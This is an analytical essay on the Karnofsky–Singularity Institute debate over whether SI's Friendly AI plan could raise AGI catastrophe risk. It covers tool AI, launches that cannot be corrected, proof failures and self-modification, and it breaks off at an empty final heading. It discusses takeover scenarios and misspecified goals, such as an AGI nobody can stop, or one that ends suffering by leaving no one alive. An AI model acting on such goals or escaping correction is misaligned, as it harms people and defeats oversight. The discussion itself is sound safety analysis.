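# Can a Safety Organisation's Approach to AGI Be Dangerous When the Concern Behind It Is Shared?

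## Where the question comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Some people hold the general concern that AGI may cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Holding this concern does not commit anyone to a particular remedy. An approach is a specific plan for developing, controlling or preventing AGI that an organisation follows or advocates. Two people who share the general concern equally can still disagree about an approach, because one thinks it lowers the risk and the other thinks it raises it.

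Holden Karnofsky drew this distinction in 2012, in an argument with the Singularity Institute (SI). He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. SI was a small research charity, with a budget of about $541,000 in 2009, that worked on the risks from AGI and hoped to build a safe AGI or help others do so. Its best-known thinker was Eliezer Yudkowsky. SI became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky is still questioning Yudkowsky about his plans.

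People kept asking GiveWell what it thought of SI. Karnofsky gave a first answer in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He wrote that the risks from AI were enormous and that it was a shame many people laughed off the discussion, but that SI was not a strong opportunity for a donor. In the comments, a reader named Paul Crowley asked how any charity for people now alive could match one that even slightly reduced existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final). Another reader, Ian Turner, replied that this reasoning works only if you can be confident that the charity's work is effective, and asked what would happen if the charity, in trying to reduce the risk, ended up bringing about the end of life.

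Crowley replied that a donor doesn't need confidence, only a belief that the donation lowers the risk on average by a non-negligible amount. That is correct, but Turner was asking whether the donation lowers or raises the risk on average. Karnofsky's complaint at this point was milder. He had not heard of any project against existential risk that he expected to make a real difference to survival, and he thought SI's work was useless but did not yet call it harmful.

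### SI's argument in six steps

The shortest summary of SI's views that Karnofsky knew of was a page on its website, so in 2012 he wrote down his own impression of them. It runs roughly as follows.

1. There is some chance that in the next 20 to 100 years someone will build an AGI, which Karnofsky took in this context to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way.
2. The AGI will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible states of the world, and will act so as to get the highest score.
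3. Its intelligence will make it so powerful that it can reshape the world to fit that function, and humans won't be able to stop it.
4. It is therefore crucial that the function be reasonably in harmony with what humans want. SI called an AGI with such a function a Friendly AI, and expected it to change the world for the better. An Unfriendly one would essentially wipe out humanity, or worse.
5. Unless the designers take great care, the function will be Unfriendly, because the things humans value are a tiny subset of the things that are possible.
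6. It is therefore crucially important to develop "Friendliness theory", so that the first strong AGI has a Friendly function. Whoever develops the theory can build the AGI directly, or spread the theory so that other developers build a Friendly one.

Most of this argument spells out the general concern about AGI. SI's approach appears in step 6, but step 2 already supports it. If every AGI must maximise some utility function, then the priority is to get that function right, and a theory of good functions is the obvious thing to fund. Someone who doubts step 2 can still fear AGI, but they will see other possible designs and treat SI's plan as one option among several.

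### The conversation of May 2011

Karnofsky had discussed the dispute a year before he published it, in a phone call on 10 May 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported SI, and Dario Amodei. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains a paraphrase of the call, edited by both Karnofsky and Tallinn, followed by six weeks of emails.

Tallinn put the probability of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He compared his state of mind to that of a patient with a terminal disease, who does not wait for the ideal moment to start looking for a cure. Karnofsky thought timing mattered a good deal, and working on AGI safety in 2011 seemed to him like designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Tallinn then said it was as though they were trying to defuse a bomb.

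Amodei thought SI's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply to whatever eventually happened. He said there might or might not be a bomb. If there was one, it might look very different from what people expected, and what we think is defusing it might set it off.

Karnofsky changed the image to a room with a bomb, where nobody knows anything about bombs and a bomb squad may be on its way. He argued that people this ignorant don't help by thinking up ideas for the squad, and should put their energy elsewhere. This is a weaker claim than Amodei's, because Karnofsky was describing effort that is wasted rather than effort that kills you.

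Tallinn's reply answers only the weaker claim. He said that intelligence had already disrupted the planet over the last hundred thousand years, so the burden of proof fell on those who held that SI's activities could not be useful, and "we should be doing everything we can". But that is bad advice if some of the things we can do would set off the bomb. In fairness to Tallinn, Amodei had only raised the possibility that SI's work would make matters worse, and it was hard to rebut because he named no mechanism.

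The two main parties, Tallinn and Karnofsky, agreed on much in their emails. Tallinn gave at least a 10% chance to AGI within two decades. Karnofsky replied that this did not sound unreasonable and that he did not see it as a key disagreement. Karnofsky had in mind an AGI that only predicts and reports, which Tallinn worried would be unsafe. Karnofsky agreed that it would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and he worried that a person would use it to seize control of the world.

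They disagreed about what the first AGI would look like and whether SI's research would be relevant to it. On 24 June Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's view as over 99% confidence that the first AGI would only advise, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to make a more dangerous kind of AGI. Tallinn gave that combination less than 10% because it had too many "ands" in it. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but was close enough for the time being. He thought the most likely outcome was that narrower AI systems would arrive earlier and make SI's work obsolete.

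### The post of 2012 and the replies

In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong, a discussion site where Yudkowsky and many of SI's supporters wrote. He explained why GiveWell would not recommend SI and made three objections to its argument. The first was that an AGI built to be Friendly would still be extraordinarily dangerous. The second was that SI had neglected "tool AI", which works out options and shows them to a person but does not carry them out. The third was that SI's scenario depended on far more conditions than it first appeared to.

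He concluded from the first two objections that SI was encouraging a more dangerous approach than ordinary software development. He argued that if SI's work on Friendliness affected the risk of human extinction, it would increase it, but he thought it far more likely that the work would have no effect. He also said that he had no tight case against SI's work, because he found SI's arguments too vague to refute properly.

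Much of the post is about whether SI was any good as an organisation. Karnofsky complained of poor endorsements, a lack of ways to test whether SI was succeeding, and a theft of $118,803 in 2009. These complaints matter to donors but have little bearing on whether the approach was dangerous, since how well a charity is run doesn't determine whether its plan is safe. Despite his criticisms of SI, Karnofsky thought existential risk was a promising cause, and suggested that people who cared about it put their money in a fund reserved for other groups in the field.

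Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of officially approved reply, and SI used fewer than 14,000. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, had read a draft of the post and conceded that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or had not been answered by SI in clear writing. In the comments on his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) listed three approved texts: that reply, a long comment on how SI was improving its management, and a separate reply by Yudkowsky.

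Yudkowsky addressed only tool AI. He argued that tools also have hidden dangers, and that making one safe would take much the same specialists as making an agent safe. An agent is an AI that chooses actions to reach a goal and carries them out. He said SI existed to house experts on the whole problem, who would learn whatever skills it turned out to require.

Muehlhauser took the same position. He wrote that if the objection about tool AI failed, the objection about Friendly AI amounted only to the claim that Friendliness theory could partly reduce the risk, which SI had been saying all along. He also made a different case for SI's work that assumed less than the six steps. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks but will not necessarily do things we like, that research can raise the chance that they do, and that we should start this research now. This argument does not require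 a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

This argument is much easier to accept because it barely contains an approach, so almost anyone who shares the general concern could agree with it. Karnofsky noticed the shift and responded in a comment. He distinguished three things SI might be doing: assembling a team to build a Friendly AGI, developing a theory for other builders to use, or reducing the risks from AGI by whatever means worked. He granted that several of his criticisms were weaker against the third. But a charity that promises to do whatever works gives a donor very little to check, so the donor needs much stronger evidence that its people are exceptional.

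He still thought SI's approach to safety was highly dangerous. SI was promoting that particular approach, as well as pointing out that AGI may be dangerous, which he believed to be a fairly common view. Even if tool AI turned out to be no safer, there might be safer approaches SI had not thought of. If SI's plan was dangerous relative to what others were doing or advocating, or even relative to approaches nobody had developed yet, that was a problem for SI.

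Muehlhauser thought they were talking past each other. He said SI's team was considering several approaches, and a self-improving agent that acted on humanity's behalf was only one of them, though he understood why people had got another impression. So part of the disagreement was about what SI's approach actually was. I think Karnofsky had the stronger case here, because SI did say that it sought to build a Friendly AI, and its theoretical work pointed that way. Even an organisation with a very broad mission spends its money on particular work, and we can compare that work with the alternatives.

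A reader raised a different objection under Muehlhauser's reply, arguing that what SI recommends hardly matters because someone will eventually build a dangerous agent anyway. If that is right, a Friendly AI only has to be safer than an AGI that someone else builds recklessly, which is a much lower bar than being safer than a cautiously designed tool.

### How widely people share the concern

Karnofsky gave no figures for his "fairly common view", and other remarks from those years seem to conflict with it. He had written in 2010 that many people laughed the subject off. In Karnofsky and Tallinn, Tallinn reports that the AI developers he talked to were often unaware of the problem, and that when they did know about it, this was often thanks to SI. But Moshe Looks, who led AGI development at Google, had urged developers at an Oxford conference to listen to Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky could point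 to three and a half pages on AI risk and Friendly AI in the field's leading textbook. I suspect "fairly common" described the people Karnofsky met better than it described AI researchers at large.

How widely the general concern was known affects the verdict on SI. If few people had heard of it and SI was spreading it, then an objection to SI's approach doesn't apply to its work in making the concern known. Tallinn thought pointing out the problem was SI's most important contribution by far.

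Many people did not share the concern, or not in SI's form. Karnofsky lists the usual doubts: AGI may be too far off to worry about, it may be less powerful than SI supposed, and it might prefer bargaining with humans to attacking them. He said he would have found SI's case strong if these had been the only objections. Two of SI's famous backers also seemed to him to disagree with it. The investor Peter Thiel appeared to want faster innovation across the board, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil appeared to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Robert Daoust, a commenter at GiveWell, preferred to help people alive today because he considered present benefits actual and risks "only 'risks'".

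Since then the concern has acquired money and large companies. Karnofsky went on to co-found and run Open Philanthropy, which, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, has been one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI risk reduction since 2015. He also sat for a time on the board of OpenAI. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI systems of its time), and is its chief executive. Karnofsky joined him there in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, to work on the company's safety policy. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. He was still at the company in early 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

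People who share the concern still disagree about how far to take it. In a 2026 essay, Amodei described the dangers of AI at length but warned against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about them in a quasi-religious way and calling for extreme action on too little evidence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, welcomed much of the essay but objected that Amodei had caricatured people more worried than himself and remained committed to racing. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the company's strategy "deeply flawed", which raises much the same question for Amodei and Karnofsky that they once put to SI.

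## What it means for an approach to be more dangerous than its alternatives

A person can believe that AGI may kill everyone and still deny that a particular plan makes this less likely, just as a person who fears house fires can object to throwing water on burning oil. The first claim is about a technology, and the second is about what happens if an organisation follows the plan. Showing that the plan helps therefore requires evidence about the plan, not just more evidence that AGI is dangerous.

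Karnofsky argued that if the people around SI already thought AGI might be dangerous, SI made little difference by saying so, and any difference it did make came from its approach. He had already distinguished the concern from the approach in a 2011 email exchange with Tallinn. Tallinn remarked that their exchange was the kind of discussion SI engaged in, and hoped that if Karnofsky saw value in it, he would see value in such discussions generally. Karnofsky replied that he did, but that he found SI to be "focusing on a particularly unhelpful subset".

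### Credit for spreading the concern

One reply is that the concern may have been common because SI spread it, as Tallinn thought, and later history gives his view some support. *Practically a Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how AI safety grew from a pet cause of "a few weird transhumanists" in the early 2000s, including Yudkowsky, into a respectable field with teams at OpenAI and DeepMind.

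But SI had already done its part to raise awareness, and a donor in 2012 was paying for the next year's work. When Karnofsky asked Tallinn whether he would rather see SI raise awareness or develop tools for making AGI safe, Tallinn said tools were clearly more valuable and that he'd like to see SI try to build them. So even on Tallinn's account, SI's greatest achievement was raising awareness, but new donations should fund its work on tools, which is the approach in question.

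Awareness also has to change what somebody does. In the comments under *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, a reader asked how he could know that his money wouldn't merely fund movement-building. One answer was that movement-building is direct progress for SI, because much of its mission is to persuade people not to do the very dangerous thing. A sceptic replied that nobody who had been likely to create an AI soon seemed to have changed their mind. A commenter could point to Moshe Looks, a Google developer who, by Muehlhauser's account, had become quite safety-conscious and supported SI. One person is weak evidence, though in 2012 there weren't many such people to persuade.

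SI also taught the concern and the remedy together. Someone who learned from SI that AGI is dangerous probably also learned that an AGI would maximise a utility function and would need a Friendly one. If the remedy is bad, teaching it undoes some of the good that the warning did.

A donor who wants to fund only the warning could try to earmark the gift, but an earmark changes what a charity does only if the charity would otherwise have spent less on that item. If it would have spent as much anyway, the gift frees money for its other work. Muehlhauser offered to honour earmarks for one purpose, an audit of SI's accounts. Another commenter advised donors never to earmark, and to give nothing to a charity they don't trust to spend the money as it sees fit.

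### What "dangerous" means here

An approach is more dangerous than an alternative if a catastrophe is more likely when the organisation follows or promotes the approach than under the alternative. Relative danger is the difference between these two probabilities, so you need both to assess it.

An approach's absolute danger is the chance that it leads to catastrophe, without comparison to any alternative. An operation that kills 15% of patients is dangerous in this sense, but it is still the right choice if the untreated disease kills 20%. SI never claimed that building a Friendly AI was safe in absolute terms. Muehlhauser agreed that it was very hard and added his own worries, including that the most careful researchers humanity can produce might not be clever enough. It was therefore not enough for Karnofsky to show that the plan was risky.

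An ineffective approach leaves the risk unchanged, which is mainly what Karnofsky (2012) expected of the Singularity Institute (SI). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he put the chance above 90% that SI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

Work that is probably useless can still be dangerous. Suppose there is a 95% chance that an organisation's work changes nothing and a 5% chance that it adds five percentage points to the risk of extinction. The work is almost certainly useless, but on average it raises the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. If you think a charity is useless, you will give your money to another one, but if you think it is harmful, you have a reason not to fund it even when there is no other charity to give to.

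Incompetence mostly changes the size of an organisation's effect. It reduces the good done by a good plan, and often the harm done by a dangerous one, because fewer people take the plan up. Karnofsky's two lines of criticism are therefore slightly in tension, because if SI's approach would raise the risk, the poor management he complained of was some protection. He hoped that SI might accept his objections and become "a better organization and more effective in its mission", but that would be good news only if SI also changed its approach. Incompetence can cause a disaster by itself when an organisation is operating something powerful, but SI had nothing of the kind in 2012.

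Nobody in this dispute alleged bad intent. GiveWell (2010) described people around SI, including Michael Vassar, as putting positive impact above other considerations, and found that their values overlapped strongly with its own. Two years later, Karnofsky praised their sincere wish to help the world and how much they valued being right. Good intentions make people more likely to drop a plan once they see that it is harmful, but do little to help them see the harm.

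### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is a world without the organisation, in which its staff and donors do things unrelated to AGI. This is the right baseline for judging whether SI's existence has made people safer.

The best existing rival, meaning the best approach that somebody already follows or advocates, is a more useful comparison for a donor or a researcher choosing where to work. Muehlhauser accepted a test of this kind. He wrote that if someone launched an organisation that was more effective than SI at reducing AI risk and just as flexible, SI should probably close and try to move its donors and best people to the new organisation. He thought it would be easier to reform SI than to build such a replacement. He also compared SI with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, and concluded that the two complemented each other because the Oxford group had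 the credibility and the published papers, while SI was free to do unusual things.

But that compares charities with each other, while the alternative Karnofsky had in mind was tool AI, a way of building software. A charity can be the best in its field and still promote a more dangerous design than ordinary programmers would have chosen.

Karnofsky's remaining baseline was an approach that nobody has developed yet but that better tools and knowledge may later make possible. How much weight it deserves depends mainly on whether it would be developed in time.

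Applied literally, the rival baseline makes every approach except the best one "dangerous", including those that save many lives. It is odd to blame a second-best plan for not being the best if both can go ahead. The comparison is fair to the extent that one plan takes the other's place.

### When a helpful plan does harm

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% with no plan, 15% under plan A and 10% under plan B. The two plans cost the same, and each lowers the risk in proportion to the money it receives. If donors don't fund A, a share *d* of A's budget goes to B, and the rest goes to things that have no effect on AGI.

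Without A, the risk is then 20 − 10*d* per cent. With A it is 15%. Funding A therefore changes the risk, in percentage points, by

15 − (20 − 10*d*) = 10*d* − 5.

| Share of A's money that B would have received (*d*) | Risk if donors don't fund A | Risk if they do | Change from funding A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 15% | −5 points |
| 0.25 | 17.5% | 15% | −2.5 points |
| 0.5 | 15% | 15% | none |
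| 0.8 | 12% | 15% | +3 points |
| 1 | 10% | 15% | +5 points |

Funding A does harm once *d* exceeds one half, even though A lowers the risk on its own. The top row is the no-organisation baseline and the bottom row is the rival baseline. Most real cases lie between them.

More generally, if A lowers the risk by *a* points and B lowers it by *b*, funding A does harm when *d* is greater than *a*/*b*. If A is useless, *a* is zero, so funding it does harm whenever it takes any money from a useful plan. Funding A is less likely to do harm if B already has most of the money it can use. Suppose extra money for B lowers the risk by only half as much as before. The change is then 5*d* − 5, which is never above zero, so funding A lowers the risk or at worst leaves it unchanged. If instead A raises the risk to 22%, the change is 10*d* + 2, so funding it does harm whatever the donors would otherwise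 have done.

Money is only one of the resources that a plan can take from its rivals. Researchers' time and the public's attention are others.

For SI, *d* was probably close to zero if B is tool AI. Karnofsky thought the software industry was building tools anyway, and SI's donors were unlikely to give their money to Google instead. So it is difficult to argue that SI was dangerous in this way.

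SI could do more damage by changing what other people build. Suppose it persuades the developer of the first AGI to follow plan A, and let *q* be the chance that this developer would otherwise have followed B rather than gone ahead with no plan. The change in risk is again 10*q* − 5, so it depends on which developer SI persuades.

Karnofsky's view implies a high *q*. He argued that a programmer greedy enough to defy conventional caution and unleash an AGI as an agent would not bother with Friendliness theory either, because it would slow the project down. If so, SI could influence only careful people, who might otherwise have built a tool. SI's supporters had a much lower opinion of the developers they hoped to influence. Frontier developers make a similar assumption today when they argue that someone less careful would build AGI if they didn't.

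Either way, you have to multiply the result by the chance that SI influences the developer who matters, which Karnofsky thought was small.

### What was SI's approach?

You can't judge whether an approach is more dangerous than its alternatives until you know what it is, and SI's approach was surprisingly hard to find out. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) opens with Karnofsky saying that he and fellow participants Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy. He then admits, "I don't really know what you guys are doing or why."

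The source of the danger differs across his three readings of SI's mission. If SI meant to build a Friendly AGI, the danger was the AGI it would eventually run. If it meant to supply a theory of Friendliness to others, the danger was what those developers would do with the theory, including creating agents they would not otherwise have built. If it meant to do whatever reduces the risk from AGI, the danger depended on which project it chose next, and an outsider can hardly estimate that in advance.

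SI's activities did not settle the matter. In an interview, Karnofsky (2011) asked SI staff to list everything they were doing. The list began with a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of the research on popular but poorly understood topics such as diet. A year later he complained that SI spent most of its time on things other than AI or theory, such as blog posts and rationality training.

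According to Muehlhauser, a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough brilliant people who cared about the problem, and SI had to build a movement before it could get either. SI's mission is therefore narrower than its activities suggest, because many of them were meant to help assemble that team.

His other defence was that the self-improving agent was only one design under consideration, so the team would have to work out which research was likely to stay relevant. One reader found this "unsettling" and thought it sounded like a way to avoid specifics. The reader was told it would be far more unsettling if SI pretended to know enough at such an early stage to commit to one approach, and replied that SI had been around for over a decade.

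An organisation that keeps its options open can abandon a dangerous design, which is a real advantage. But after ten years a donor may reasonably want it to choose something.

By 2013 MIRI had largely chosen technical research, though its leaders gave different reasons for it. Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope that MIRI could give its results to some random AGI project that was about to destroy the world and thereby make its AI safe. He thought the successful project didn't have to be MIRI's, but it would have to work from the ground up with far more concern than he saw in any AI project at the time.

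Muehlhauser's reasons were more scattered. He expected technical work to produce strategic insights, attract cleverer people and win more attention from academics. He also said that other groups had taken over community-building and much of the rest. A donor judging the risk can ignore most of these motives and look at what the next donation would fund, which by then was mostly mathematics.

A broad mission partly protects an organisation from the charge that its approach is dangerous. If SI would have dropped the Friendly agent on learning that it was a mistake, the danger of that design can't simply be attributed to SI. But Karnofsky answered that a broad mission also raises the standard of proof. A donor to a narrow mission can find out who else is doing the same work, compare their qualifications and check whether the promised results appear, while a donor to a broad one has to trust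 the people running it.

Muehlhauser had offered some evidence for trusting them: Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, his Harry Potter fan fiction (which had caught the attention of mathematicians and programmers), and SI's Singularity Summit conference. Karnofsky had enjoyed all of these but didn't think they were enough.

However, the need for a higher standard of proof is not evidence that an approach is harmful. On the broad reading, Karnofsky can therefore conclude only that SI hasn't shown it deserves this much trust, not that its approach is dangerous.

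When a reader asked for extraordinary evidence that SI could use money to reduce existential risk, Yudkowsky replied that large consequences don't make a claim improbable. He gave the example of global warming, where standard physics already predicts that carbon dioxide traps heat, so we should act on the physics without waiting for stronger proof. This is a good answer to someone who dismisses AGI risk because it sounds dramatic. But it is a weaker defence of SI's plan, because no established theory predicted that research on Friendliness would make AGI safer.

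### From the cause to the organisation

A case for supporting SI has to show that SI lowers AGI risk, and by more than the same money would elsewhere. Karnofsky thought that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both considered it enough that the risk is overwhelmingly important and that SI compares well with the other groups working on it. But the best group in a field can be useless or harmful, and Tallinn could count only two to five safety-conscious research groups in this field. If the only plan raises the risk from 20% to 22%, it is the best plan available, but nobody should fund it.

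Yudkowsky himself more carefully distinguished the claim that people ought to be reducing existential risk from the claim that SI is the most efficient way to do it. If SI is the most efficient way to reduce the risk, it must at least reduce it, so anyone who accepts both claims has a reason to donate to it. But the second claim then includes everything that Karnofsky disputed. He objected that Muehlhauser's case for AI as the most important risk covered only how good it would be to handle the problem well, and left out how likely a donor was to be able to help.

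Karnofsky rejected "Organization Y is the only one working on it" as a reason to support Organization Y. He pointed out that people estimating what a new venture will achieve tend to think of the organisations they have heard of, which are mostly the ones that succeeded. He would have been extremely wary of a group that seemed poorly suited to its task, even if he had fully believed in its mission and seen nobody else pursuing it.

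Karnofsky (2016) recalled a different argument from most of the SI supporters he met, who thought the goal so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make SI the best charity. For some time he took this to be his main disagreement with them. SI's leaders rejected the argument too, and held that the chance was not tiny. The argument is especially weak when the dispute is about danger, because high stakes magnify a tiny chance of causing extinction as much as a tiny chance of preventing it. A donor therefore can't tell from the stakes which of the two they are funding.

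Karnofsky recommended that donors who cared about existential risk use a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants to charities later. One person could set up such a fund for several donors, with "existential risk" in its name. Karnofsky thought SI's approach raised the risk, but even apart from that, he believed that holding money back in this way would serve SI's mission better than donating to SI, because it gave SI an incentive to improve. He did not want to take this to the extreme, and thought the case for SI having some money was stronger than the case for it having as much as it did.

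Muehlhauser objected that the charity administering such a fund isn't obliged to follow the donor's wishes. Karnofsky named three large providers that he doubted would ever overrule a donor, and Muehlhauser looked into it and agreed. Muehlhauser also objected that SI was improving quickly and needed money to keep improving. This answers the argument about incentives fairly well, but it doesn't address the argument about danger, since a more productive SI would make things worse if its approach raised the risk.

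With the invented numbers, the advice depends on *p*, the chance that the fund finds a plan as good as B and pays for it in time. Holding the money back lowers the risk by 10*p* points on average, and funding A lowers it by 5, so holding back is better only if *p* is more than one half. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked Karnofsky for something very close to *p*: what an organisation fit for the broad mission would look like, and how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if a large share of SI's donors moved their money into such funds. Muehlhauser wanted to hear the answer too. The question was fair, because money protects nobody until someone spends it. But the answer matters only if SI's plan lowered the risk. If the plan raised it, donors did better to keep their money in the fund even if they never found anything else to support.

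## The argument that a Friendly AI would itself be dangerous

Karnofsky's first objection concerns the case in which SI builds the Friendly AI it set out to build. He asked readers to suppose that SI has created an AGI vastly more intelligent than any human, and has what it believes is an airtight formal argument that the AGI's utility function is Friendly. In this scenario, 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked the argument, and SI then switches the AGI on and lets it reshape the world. Karnofsky estimated a more than 90% chance of a disaster about as bad as an Unfriendly AGI would cause.

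Karnofsky assumes here, for the sake of argument, that SI has the competence and outside reviewers he found lacking elsewhere in his post, so better management would not answer the objection. His argument has four premises.

1. Once SI launches the AGI, nobody will be able to stop or correct it.
2. A small error in its design is enough to cause a catastrophe.
3. Complex plans usually fail without feedback, meaning a chance to try something, see what goes wrong and fix it.
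4. SI's plan allows no such chance, because the launch is the first real test of the theory.

Karnofsky took the premises about power and small errors from SI's own case, so SI could hardly reject them. The premise about feedback was his own. He called it an intuition and admitted that he had no tight argument for his estimate.

Readers on LessWrong looked for evidence in ordinary software. One guessed that nearly all complex programs do something unexpected the first time they run. Another pointed to NASA's space shuttle software, whose last three versions had 420,000 lines and one error each. But NASA reached that error rate after years of debugging, and it could run the software in simulation before flight. Both gave NASA feedback, so the example mostly supports Karnofsky.

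A commenter in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a LessWrong discussion of this part of the post, doubted that anyone had proposed doing without tests and called it "a very silly thing to do". SI's leaders did think that tests could not settle whether an AI was safe. In a 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky said he would trust statistics about repeated draws from a barrel whose contents never change. He said that ten thousand simulations followed by one real-world launch are different, because the launch takes place in new conditions and a superintelligence would alter many things that no earlier test had varied.

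Yudkowsky agreed with Karnofsky that nobody can fully test the launch in advance. Karnofsky saw this as a reason not to launch, but it made Yudkowsky want a proof.

### What a proof can get wrong

The simplest failure is a flaw in the proof, where some step does not follow from the earlier ones. The 100 reviewers help most with this kind of failure. If each had an independent 5% chance of spotting the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same things, so the real protection is weaker.

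A valid proof can also rest on a formal definition of safety that doesn't match the values the programmers have in mind. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) gives an example involving AIs that give advice. If the criterion is how happy the human is, the AI has a reason to persuade the human to take drugs. Mathematicians could correctly prove that an AI meets this criterion perfectly.

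Or the formal definition may capture exactly what the programmers meant, but what they meant may have catastrophic consequences that nobody anticipated. For example, if they want a world without suffering and define that goal accurately, an AGI can achieve it by leaving nobody alive.

Finally, the AGI's model of the world may be wrong even if its utility function is safe. Karnofsky mentioned possible flaws in its prior (what it assumes before seeing evidence) and in its way of matching observations to predictions. Such flaws might not show until the AGI had greatly changed its surroundings. For instance, an AGI could predict people's needs well at first but badly once it had rebuilt the world for them.

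Muehlhauser accepted much of this. He added that an AGI's values might change for the worse when it revises its basic categories of what exists, and that the idea of Friendly AI might even be incoherent. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but there is no comparable evidence that an agent can stably optimise the world according to a set of preferences.

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, another LessWrong post, argues that compromises and errors would creep into the implementation, so even a theoretically Friendly design would need the same safeguards as an unproven one. In an essay on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel argued more generally that a mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions. He added that SI rarely made clear what it meant by "provably" safe.

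These failures do not by themselves give a 90% chance of disaster. If the proof, the definition, the values and the world model each have an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of disaster. For that to reach 90%, each of the four could have at most a 56% chance of being right. Karnofsky did expect failures he hadn't thought of, but at 80% each, it would take eleven independent conditions to bring the chance of success below 10%. The conditions probably aren't independent either. A team careful enough to get the definition right is more likely to get the rest right, which makes overall success likelier than the multiplication suggests.

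His figure is therefore best read as a judgement about how such projects go. Even a much lower figure, such as 20%, would be alarming, since few people would board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing.

### The comparison with cryptography

Karnofsky illustrated his worry with a comment by Wei Dai, who had experience in cryptography. Cryptographers do something similar to proving an AI Friendly. They define what an attacker can do and what counts as breaking a scheme, then try to prove that no such attacker can break it, usually by assuming that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve. Dai observed that even after decades of research, these proofs often turned out to be wrong or to rely on a wrong definition of security. He expected proofs of Friendliness to be more error-prone, probably by a large margin, and thought there would not be decades to refine them.

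Another reader asked Dai why he compared Friendliness with security, when proofs that an ordinary algorithm is correct seem to fail less often than security proofs. Dai suggested two reasons. People can test algorithms and discard the bad ones before trying to prove anything, and correctness is easier to define than security. He thought Friendliness was worse than security on both counts.

I find this the best support for Karnofsky's objection because it relies on the record of a field that has tried something similar, rather than on an intuition about complex plans. The similarity also goes further than Dai's comment describes. Just as an attacker searches for whatever the definition of security left out, an AGI searching for the highest score will find whatever the definition of Friendliness left out, even if it isn't hostile to its makers.

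The comparison may also exaggerate the danger, since a scheme with a faulty proof can still be secure in practice. How reassuring this is depends on whether the premise that small errors are fatal is correct. If an AGI could be slightly wrong about human values and still leave people reasonably well off, many failed proofs would do little harm.

One commenter expected several generations of AIs that do not improve themselves to come before any self-improving AGI, and thought these earlier AIs would be much better than people at finding proofs. Such AIs could remove many errors from a proof, but it is less obvious that they could tell whether people had asked them to prove the right thing.

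### Yudkowsky's answer to the 90% figure

Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky might be attacking a caricature in which SI proves a theorem and then trusts it completely. SI wanted proofs mainly for self-modification. Each time an AGI rewrites its own code, it might corrupt its goals. If each rewrite independently corrupts them with probability *p*, the goals survive *n* rewrites with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a thousand, that probability is 37% after 1,000 rewrites and less than 1% after 5,000. A proof that self-modification keeps the goals stable would remove this accumulating risk. Yudkowsky said that with such a proof "the AI might work", but that without any proofs doom was guaranteed.

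He agreed that safety depends mostly on proving the right thing, because most goals that sound plausible at first would lead an AI to kill you even if you proved them stable. He said that 90% was too low if SI relied on proof alone.

But Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could be so confident of failure if he had allowed for a great effort to choose the right theorem. Yudkowsky argued that the human mind and the things people want are complicated but finite, and that SI also hoped to give the AGI ways to detect its designers' errors. He asked what Karnofsky knew in advance that 100 intelligent and experienced people would all miss.

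Karnofsky does not need to name the error they would miss. A person can know that most first versions of complex systems fail without knowing why the next one will. Dai's comparison is evidence of that kind. But Yudkowsky is right that this evidence supports serious doubt better than it supports any particular number.

The appeal to finite complexity helps SI less than it seems to, because people would still have to find all the serious errors before the launch. One reader asked how anyone knew that the problem was finite, and noted that hackers had recently broken into Google's Chrome browser by chaining 14 bugs together. Chrome is finite too, and its programmers still missed the bugs. Yudkowsky himself wrote that he would be "pretty relaxed" if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong, but Karnofsky thought those conditions were missing.

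They also disagreed about what success would look like. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that anyone who could get a complex AGI to a genuine 90% guarantee could almost certainly push it to 99.99999%. He did not believe statistical testing could reach even 90%. Jacob Steinhardt, who took part in the conversation with Karnofsky, doubted that formal theorem-proving would be enough either. Muehlhauser replied that it wouldn't have to be, because engineers would prove some properties, test some parts and build in spare hardware, as they do for a robot sent to Mars. Steinhardt pointed out that Mars is an unusually simple environment for a machine.

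### When a launch is still the safer choice

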